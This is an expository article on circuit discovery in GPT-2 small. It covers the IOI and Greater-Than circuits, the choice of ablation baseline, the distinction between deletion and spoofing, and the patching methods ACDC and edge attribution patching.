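# Circuit discovery in neural networks and its reliance on corrupted baselines

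## Circuits, tasks and the two standard examples

A circuit is the small set of components and connections in a trained neural network that carries out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Circuit discovery is the search for such sets. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn the computations of trained networks back into algorithms a person can read. Most methods overwrite a value inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and record how the output changes. The new value usually comes from a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original (clean) prompt but lacks the information the task needs. The circuit a method finds therefore depends partly on the corrupted prompt. Some newer methods do not use a corrupted prompt, and how much they gain from this is an open question.

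Much of the evidence comes from one model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still used it for the main results because no other model worked with all the earlier discovery methods.

### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it.

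Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small networks with one hidden layer) add to the vector at each position. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a query at one position, compares it with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and produces a weighted mix of the values at those positions. MLPs transform what is already at a position. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

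In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with x_i for the stream that enters layer i, one layer does this:

x_{i+1} = x_i + Σ_h Δ_h(x_i) + Δ_mlp(x_i^mid)

Each Δ_h is the output of one head, and x_i^mid is the stream after all the heads in that layer have added their outputs. Because every layer follows this formula, the stream at any depth is the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The input to a head in layer 9 is therefore a sum, with one term from head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, both counted from zero), another from the MLP of layer 5, and so on. An experimenter can change one term and leave the others as they were.

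The graph's nodes are the components. Wherever a component f takes a sum a + b as input, the graph has an edge from a to f and another from b to f. A head in layer 0 can therefore have a direct edge to an MLP in layer 11, although the running code never computes that link separately. The graph leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the sum before each component uses it and so makes each term's contribution depend on the others.

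One can count the edges in GPT-2 small by hand. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, plus an input node and an output node. Each head receives three edges from the input node and from every node in earlier layers, one each for its query, key and value, which read the residual stream separately. Each MLP receives one edge from each of those nodes and from each head in its own layer, and the output node receives one from every other node. There are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923. The extra 432 edges amount to three per head and are presumably the links inside each head from its query, key and value to its output.

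### What a circuit is relative to

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They intentionally make this definition depend on the method. Researchers must choose a set of prompts, a measure of the output and a level of detail before they search for a circuit, and changing any of these can produce a different circuit for what looks like the same behaviour.

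The size of the graph depends heavily on its level of detail. If a head's query, key and value share one edge, the GPT-2 graph shrinks to about 11,600 edges. If each token position gets its own copy of every node, the graph becomes much larger. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) puts the average graph for one standard task at about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Coarser graphs can also hide the separate roles of a single component. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one attention head does different jobs at two positions, but Conmy and colleagues could not tell the two jobs apart because their graph for that task did not separate positions.

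As for the output, two measures dominate. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one "John":

- Full model: Mary 0.60, John 0.10, all other words 0.30. Logit difference = ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79.
- Circuit: Mary 0.30, John 0.05, all other words 0.65. Logit difference = ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79.

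By this measure the circuit is perfect, although it has moved half of Mary's probability to other words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. For every possible next token it takes the full model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the full model's probability and the circuit's, and adds these up. With the same numbers, and all other words lumped together:

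- KL = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.65)
- KL = 0.416 + 0.069 − 0.232 = 0.253

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, whereas a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's. Conmy and colleagues saw the logit difference vary between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single search. They came to prefer KL divergence, which also doesn't require the researcher to name a right and a wrong answer. This preference is a rule of thumb, since their search did better with the logit difference on the Python task.

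### Indirect object identification

Researchers have tested most methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting the last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated sentences for it from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. A later post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, reports that the model fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa", when run on all 9 million sentences that the templates with the subject named first can produce.

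A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
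| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
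| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the reverse, lowering the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Heads 0 and 7 in layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 in layer 10; heads 2 and 9 in layer 11 | Mostly take over when the Name Movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching, a technique they introduced. It replaces one head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, which in their case was the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affects only one chosen destination directly, and all other heads keep their values from the clean prompt. If the logit difference falls, the route from that head to that destination matters.

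The first round patched the paths from individual heads to the output. Patching three heads markedly lowered the logit difference, and patching two others markedly raised it. The first three attend mostly to the indirect object, and in a separate test on names in general they copied the name in over 95 per cent of cases, so they were named Name Movers. Patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries then revealed the four S-Inhibition heads. Further rounds traced back from those to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and from the Induction heads to the Previous Token heads.

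Each round also needed experiments to determine what the new heads did. For the S-Inhibition heads, the team built six variants of the dataset to separate the effect of which name had occurred twice from the effect of where it had first occurred. Position mattered more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

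The backup heads were discovered by accident. To check whether they had missed any copying heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, replacing their outputs so that these no longer carried their normal information. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the Negative Name Movers had become less negative, with one even turning positive. The team guessed that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours spare capacity, but they did not test this. The class of backup heads is loosely defined. Its eight members were chosen by an arbitrary cut-off on effect size, and only four behave much like real Name Movers. The outer boundary of the circuit is also uncertain, as an earlier version of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads and the final version lists 26.

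Backup heads are awkward for anyone who finds circuits by removing things, since a part can matter a great deal in normal operation and still leave hardly a trace when it goes. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues proposed three separate tests of a finished circuit:

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit, with everything else ablated, performs the task as well as the full model. Theirs came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of its performance. (Later papers rescale this score in several ways.)
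- *Completeness* asks whether the circuit contains every part that the model uses, spare ones included. To test it, one removes the same group of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that both suffer equally.
- *Minimality* asks whether every part is needed. A head passes if removing it makes a difference at least once some other heads are gone. All 26 passed, though for some the difference was about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

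The circuit fell short on completeness. It did well when the team removed random groups of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging groups, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. These groups mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody could interpret. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit, yet it was plainly less complete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

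Another gap is that the analysis covers only attention heads, and the team left every MLP running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm to the behaviour, but removing all of them together destroyed it.

Even so, one of the account's predictions held. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause more errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the final clause, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John caused no similar increase. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) later gave some support for the link from Previous Token heads to induction heads. It tested all 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2's heads and found that, for every induction head, head 4.11, one of the two Previous Token heads, ranked first among the heads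 that feed its keys.

### Greater-Than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied the same approach to a numerical task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41. Since there are many right answers, they measured the total probability of the years above 41 minus the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 small averages 81.7 per cent on this measure. The corrupted prompt uses "01" as the last two digits of the start year, so almost any continuation is valid and a component that reads those digits no longer favours the late years.

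This circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which the IOI analysis had set aside. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 make the comparison. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of exactly the years greater than the start year. When only the circuit's paths ran on the clean prompt and everything else ran on the corrupted one, the score was 72.7 per cent, about nine tenths of the original. When the prompts were swapped, it fell to −36.6 per cent.

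### From hand-found circuits to automated search

Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the IOI circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. Later work adopted the IOI study's backward search from the output, its paired corrupted prompts and its three tests, and used the circuit itself as a reference for judging new methods. Conmy and colleagues translated both hand-found circuits into lists of edges, 1,041 for IOI and 262 for Greater-Than, so that they could score an algorithm against them. For IOI, they joined every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the original diagram had an arrow, including pairs that nobody had tested individually, and they warn that the result is not fully reliable as ground truth.

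The argument for automating the search is that doing it by hand takes so much work. Five people produced an account of one narrow task in one small model, and they still lacked time for some of the checks they wanted. Each round of path patching covers every head in the model, and someone must then look at the results, decide which heads matter and choose the next destination. Conmy and colleagues credit the early circuits to "considerable effort and intuition" and regard the reliance on human inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models or more complicated behaviour. The repetitive part is easy to specify as an optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) defines it as finding the subgraph below a given size whose output distribution is closest to the full model's. With some 32,000 edges, there are too many subgraphs to try them all, so the methods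 differ in how they avoid an exhaustive search. The first widely used method, from Conmy and colleagues, took eight minutes on a single graphics processor to return an IOI circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

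## What replaces a component that is removed

When researchers remove an attention head from GPT-2, they have to replace its output with some value, called the baseline, because every later component receives a sum that includes that output. Leaving the term out of the sum has the same effect as using a baseline of zero. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced the output of each head outside their IOI circuit with its average over their corrupted prompts, so the circuit's score of 87 per cent is relative to that average. A different baseline can give a different score, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it may also change which circuit a search returns for the same model and task.

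### Six baselines for one head

Let A(x) be the value that component A computes on prompt x, and M(x) the model's output. M_A(x, a) is the output on the same prompt when an experimenter overwrites A(x) with some value a and lets every later component recompute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage with what they call the ablation loss gap:

Gap = E_x [ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

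E_x is the average over the task's prompts. L is a loss, here the KL divergence between the full model's output and the ablated model's. A gap of zero means the ablation did not change the model's output on those prompts.

For example, head 9.9, a Name Mover, normally raises the score of "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table shows what the head contributes under each baseline. In the formulas, x′ is another prompt from the same task, picked at random independently of x.

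| Baseline | Value a | What head 9.9 contributes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | E_x′[A(x′)] | Its average output over many IOI sentences, a blend of many names |
| Resampled value | A(x′) | Its output on one other IOI sentence, for instance a vector that raises "Anna" |
| Corrupted prompt | A(π(x)), where π rewrites x | Its output on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" |
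| Gaussian noise | A(x + ε), with ε random | Its output after random numbers have blurred the second "John" |
| Learned constant | a* = argmin_a E_x[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))] | One fixed vector, the same for every sentence, chosen to do the least damage |

In the noise row, the experimenter adds noise ε to the key tokens' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The standard deviation of ε is usually three times that of the embeddings. The experimenter can also add noise directly to the component's output, which gives a = A(x) + ε. Wang and colleagues use a baseline that combines the methods in the mean and corrupted-prompt rows.

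No formula gives the learned constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to shrink the gap. They also restrict each constant to the directions in which the head can write, so that it cannot add anything to the residual stream that the head could not.

Even the mean needs care when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but only the longest IOI prompt reaches the last position. The mean there would be that prompt's own value, which is the information the ablation should remove. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt into one mean. They do not ablate the padding token at the start, whose value is the same for every prompt.

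### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. One is deletion, the loss of information about the prompt. For example, without head 9.9's normal output, the later layers lack one of the signals favouring "Mary".

Spoofing means inserting wrong information. The new value may belong to a different prompt, and the model then produces the output it would give for that prompt. For example, replacing head 9.9's output with its vector for "Anna" raises the score of "Anna" even when the name isn't in the sentence. The new value may also conflict with the information in the other components. The later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so there is no reason to expect sensible output.

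Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible prompts and relies on one component to tell them apart. With slightly softened numbers, suppose that the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99:

- Information deleted, so the model gives 0.50 to each answer: KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.50) = 0.64
- Value from the other prompt inserted, so the right answer gets 0.01: KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.50

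Resampling picks the same prompt or the other one, each half the time, so its average loss is 2.25. That is about three and a half times the loss from deletion alone, although both procedures remove the same information. In the original version the model is completely certain, so the loss from inserting the wrong value is infinite.

The more common complaint about ablation is that it takes the model "off distribution", into states it never reached in training. Li and Janson think this criterion is too crude for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to it produces a combination the model has never computed. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. An ordinary value can also do a lot of harm if it comes from the wrong prompt.

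Zero would be a fair baseline in a model that had learned to treat zero as "no information". Training with dropout, which repeatedly sets random parts of the model to zero, encourages this. But retraining a model to study it produces a different model, and Li and Janson expect the redundancy that comes with dropout to make it harder to locate the parts that do each job.

### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

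Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial if it may depend on the prompt. Ablations that use zero, the mean, a resampled value or a learned constant are all total.

Noise and corrupted prompts both remove only part of the original information. A corrupted prompt keeps most of the original words. In the example above, it still contains "went to the store" and "gave a drink to", so the head's value on the corrupted prompt can still reflect the sentence's template and length.

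All total ablations delete everything that the component carried about the particular prompt. If one of them leaves a larger gap than another, Li and Janson argue, the excess must come from spoofing. They therefore look for the total ablation with the smallest gap, and prove that it is always the learned constant. Write g(a) for the gap when the same constant a replaces A(x) on every prompt:

g(a) = E_x [ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

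1. By definition, a* is the constant with the smallest g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. Any total ablation picks its replacement from some distribution without regard to x. (A fixed constant is a distribution with one value.) The prompts that happen to receive a given a are therefore a fair sample of all prompts, and their average loss is g(a).
3. The gap of the whole method is the average of g(a) over the values it picks. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it, so Gap = E_a[g(a)] ≥ g(a*).

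The second step fails for corrupted prompts. A given value of A(π(x)) occurs only on the prompts whose corrupted versions produce it, and the average loss on these may well be below g(a*). In the extreme case, a "corruption" that leaves the prompt unchanged removes nothing and has a gap of zero. The proof therefore does not establish whether a corrupted prompt will leave a larger or smaller gap than the learned constant, and one has to measure it.

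The guarantee also covers only the exact minimum, and gradient descent may find a constant that is good but not the best. The smallest gap is the right measure of importance only if importance means how well the model could have done without the component, which Li and Janson assume rather than prove. They concede that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure as correct.

Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing remains. If a component normally conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that is neutral between the possibilities. A well-chosen constant could also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms idle would waste the model's capacity. I am less ready to dismiss it, because the IOI circuit contains backup heads.

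Mean ablation is a special case of replacing a component's output A(x) with the best constant a. Suppose that A(x) is a single number, that the model's output depends on it linearly, as m(x)·a + b(x) when the component is set to a, with m independent of A, and that the loss is squared distance. The term b(x) cancels, and the expected loss between the original and ablated outputs is E[m²] · E[(a − A(x))²], which is smallest when a is the mean of A(x). The mean is therefore a reasonable guess at the best constant for a component whose effects are roughly linear, but most of a transformer is far from linear, and the mean can be a poor guess there.

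### The baselines compared on single components

Li and Janson tested five of these baselines, plus the average over corrupted prompts, on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the same kind of corrupted prompt as Wang and colleagues. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately and ranked the components by gap. They then correlated each ranking with the one from corrupted prompts, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

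| Baseline | Rank correlation with corrupted prompts | Average gap | Learned constant's gap as a share of this one (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resampled value | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Learned constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

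For the median component, using a different constant that carries just as little information about the prompt eliminates about two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the gap under zero ablation. Li and Janson take this to mean that the older total ablations mostly measure spoofing.

For the median component, the gap under the learned constant is 89 per cent as large as the gap under corrupted prompts. The average gap, however, is more than eight times as large under corrupted prompts as under the learned constant, so a minority of components must have much larger gaps under corrupted prompts.

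The rank correlation also needs some caution because it uses corrupted prompts as the standard. Li and Janson chose them because they consider them the best earlier estimate of deletion, at least where good ones exist. The correlation of 0.907 shows that a learned constant can largely reproduce the ranking from corrupted prompts without a second prompt, but not that the ranking is right. The result also comes from a single task, IOI, for which corrupted prompts are easy to write. Li and Janson then used learned constants for whole circuits, where the gaps were again smaller than with corrupted prompts.

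### What it means for a component not to matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test an explanation of a network by swapping every internal value that the explanation implies can be swapped without harm. This requires first deciding what it means to claim that a component doesn't matter, and the case for resampling starts from that question.

Redwood Research proposes that calling a component unimportant to a behaviour means that the behaviour may depend on what the component's outputs are generally like, but not on which prompt produced them. Resampling tests this directly, because it replaces the component's output with a real one from an unrelated prompt. People can't mean the stronger claim that nothing uses the output, since replacing it with enormous numbers would then be harmless, and in practice that would wreck the model's behaviour.

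Replacing a component's output with zero or its mean tests something different from replacing it with its output on a corrupted prompt. Redwood Research objects that zero and mean replacements take the model off distribution in an unprincipled way, affect measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model may rely on. A component that always outputs either +1 or −1 can have a mean of 0, a value it never produces. A learned constant also removes variation the model may rely on, because it is the same for every prompt.

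Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the test is clear. If later layers ignore the information in a component, replacing it with wrong information does no harm. Any damage from resampling is therefore evidence against the claim that the component is irrelevant, and spoofing is not a flaw in a test of that claim. It becomes a flaw when someone reads the size of the damage as the size of the component's contribution. Suppose that two Name Movers both copy "Mary" and either would be enough. Silencing one does little damage, but making it write "Anna" counteracts the other and may do a great deal. The first result shows whether the model needs the head, and the second shows how much influence the head has.

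### The case for corrupted prompts

The usual advice is to use corrupted prompts where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give precision as the main reason. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its internal values reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting a component to zero can hurt the answer if the component carries any of this information. Replacing the component's value with its value on a second prompt lets the researcher choose which information to change. "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, whereas an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language.

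Patching between two prompts misses components whose values are the same on both. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that establish that the answer is a country. Those components can count as "ablated" while still working normally.

Means, resampled values and constants learned on IOI sentences can, like corrupted prompts, preserve information common to all IOI sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation is the only total ablation sure to remove it. A circuit found with zero ablation may therefore need extra components to supply information that the other baselines already provide.

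A corrupted prompt also allows two kinds of experiment. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. (The name is unfortunate, since no random noise need be involved.) Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run and looks for what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images:

- If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone achieves nothing.
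- If A or B is enough, noising either one alone does nothing, but denoising either one restores the output.

The Name Movers and their backups resemble the second case.

The other argument is that corrupted prompts keep the internal values realistic. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared corrupted prompts with Gaussian noise on IOI. One version changed the second "John" to "Mary", which gives another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer. The other added noise to that token's embedding. On 500 clean prompts, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the token preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged. Under noise, attention was split between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

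Zhang and Nanda then tried to repair the corrupted runs by restoring the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean one, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after the token swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, one of the Duplicate Token heads, appear to harm the task, although other evidence indicates that it helps. They suspect that the noise disrupts this head directly, since it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding. They call these results tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information.

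Noise can also be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the customary level. Redwood Research similarly notes that noise added to internal values may have no effect if those values are much larger than the noise.

Li and Janson's distinction qualifies the argument from realism. Even when both prompts are ordinary sentences, the patched run mixes the two, and a realistic value from the wrong sentence is still spoofing. Corrupted prompts reduce incoherent spoofing because the two sentences share most of their words, but the model can still answer the prompt that the patched value came from.

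Two-prompt patching is still the standard procedure. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for people outside the field, teaches it with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum.

### The case against corrupted prompts

Researchers have to design new corrupted prompts for each task, because the "01" years used in Greater-Than and the unrelated names used in IOI do not carry over to other tasks. Li and Janson point out that each new design involves a subjective decision about which information is relevant.

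The two prompts must also line up token by token, because patching copies the value at each position to the same position in the other run. Li and Janson take their resampling results as a sign of how much this alignment matters. Resampling did relatively little damage on Greater-Than, where every prompt follows one template, and much more on IOI, where two random sentences may differ at nearly every position. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

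For some tasks, aligned pairs are hard or impossible to find. Li and Janson give three examples:

- *Modifiers.* "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ by one word, but that word moves everything after it. The value for "city" would land on "in", and so on down the sentence.
- *Order.* "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" and the same instructions reversed contain the same information in different places, so the swap changes many positions at once.
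- *Spelling.* A misspelt word often splits into more tokens than the correct one.

Corrupted inputs are even harder to define for broader behaviours, such as keeping sentences grammatical or reasoning about what people believe. A researcher might want to find which components contribute to these behaviours in ordinary text rather than in sentences built from a template, but it is unclear what the corrupted version of an arbitrary paragraph would be.

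Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when tokens don't align or no similar token exists. Li and Janson would use a learned constant instead. In their work on whole circuits, they train a single vector per component and insert it at every position after the first, so they need neither aligned tokens nor a second prompt. This requires a training run, and the resulting vectors depend on the prompts used in that run. The best constants also change whenever the set of ablated components changes, which makes them impractical for any search that tests thousands of candidate circuits one after another.

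## Scoring connections one at a time, by patching or by gradient

After choosing a baseline, a researcher has to find out which of the model's thousands of connections matter. The most direct approach is to change one connection at a time and record the effect on the output. Some methods do this by running the model again for every connection. Others estimate the effects from gradients, which give how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly.

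A toy example helps to compare them. Two connections carry the numbers a and b into a component that computes

f = a + b − ab

Both numbers are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 0 only if both inputs are 0, so the component is a logical OR, and either input alone is enough to make the output 1. A component that computes f = ab is a logical AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

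### Two directions of patching

Write L for the measure of the output, x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted prompt, and e(x) for the value that edge e carries on x. Noising and denoising then give two different effects for the same edge:

- Noising effect = L(x, with e set to e(x′)) − L(x)
- Denoising effect = L(x′, with e set to e(x)) − L(x′)

In the OR example, the noising effect of each input is 0 and the denoising effect is 1. In the AND example, the noising effect of each input is −1 and the denoising effect is 0.

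Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of which values the model needs to maintain its behaviour, and denoising as a test of which values are enough to restore it when added to what the corrupted run already supplies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most circuit discovery uses noising. The OR example shows what noising can miss.

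The path patching that Wang and colleagues used on IOI is noising restricted to a route between two components. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. Save the value that the receiving component would have computed.
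4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receiving component with the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

The frozen heads in the third pass block every route that runs through another head. However, Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in that pass, so one head can still influence another through the MLPs between them. An edge in the GPT-2 graph is narrower, since it covers only the sender's own term in the receiver's input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later generalised the technique. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the generalised version works on any computational graph and can patch any number of paths at once.

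### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). Let G be the full graph and H the part of it that remains at a given moment. To run H, the algorithm runs the clean prompts but gives every edge outside H its value from the corrupted prompts. The researcher sets a threshold τ, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with H = G, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
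2. At the current node, remove one incoming edge temporarily, which gives H_new.
3. Compute KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H), averaged over the prompts.
4. If the increase is below τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

ACDC therefore tests each edge in a network from which it has already removed other edges. In the OR example (using the change in f in place of the KL divergence), removing the first input doesn't change f, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second would now take the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the search determines which input ACDC keeps. In the AND example, it keeps both.

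The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but not the total. The KL divergence starts at zero, because the algorithm first compares G with itself, and its final value is the sum of all the changes along the way:

KL(G‖H_final) < τ × (number of edges removed)

Many small losses can therefore add up to a large one. The graph of the small model that completes Python documentation has 1,377 edges. With τ = 0.005, Conmy and colleagues obtained a circuit of 258 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33. With τ = 0.095, they obtained 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2. The mean logit difference fell from 0.48 in the full model to −1.7 in this smaller circuit, which means that on average it gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. A 37-edge circuit that other researchers had drawn by hand did about as badly.

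ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that researchers found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. They make up about a quarter of the 262 edges in the reference list for that circuit.

That run used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. Its result makes the method look better than it is. Conmy and colleagues also tried many thresholds and summarised the agreement with the hand-found circuit as an AUC (area under the curve), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Greater-Than, the AUC was 0.853 with the KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. On IOI, it was 0.869 with the KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. They conclude that ACDC is not robust.

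The choice of measure also affects which components ACDC can find. The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit lower the score of the right answer, so a search for a high logit difference tends to drop them. With that measure, ACDC did not find them at any threshold. With the KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads that the IOI study had not documented.

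The search needs a forward pass over the prompts for every edge it tests. The GPT-2 small graph with separate queries, keys and values needs up to 32,923 passes for a single threshold. The eight-minute IOI run used only 50 sentences from one template and a graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. A larger model has more edges, and each pass takes longer.

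### Edge attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. If the output changes along a nearly straight line as a value moves from clean to corrupted, then the slope at the start multiplied by the distance gives the total change. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to every edge in the graph and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, the score is

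EAP(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(x)

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L(x) is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v, computed on the clean prompt. The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results.

EAP needs three passes. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every z′_u, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every z_u, and a backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The input to v is a sum, so a small change to it has the same effect on L whichever term the change comes from. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient, and scoring them only requires multiplying stored vectors. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top k, so edges that hurt performance on the task can also enter the circuit.

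ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues describe. Even so, scoring edges by gradient reduces the number of passes from tens of thousands to three.

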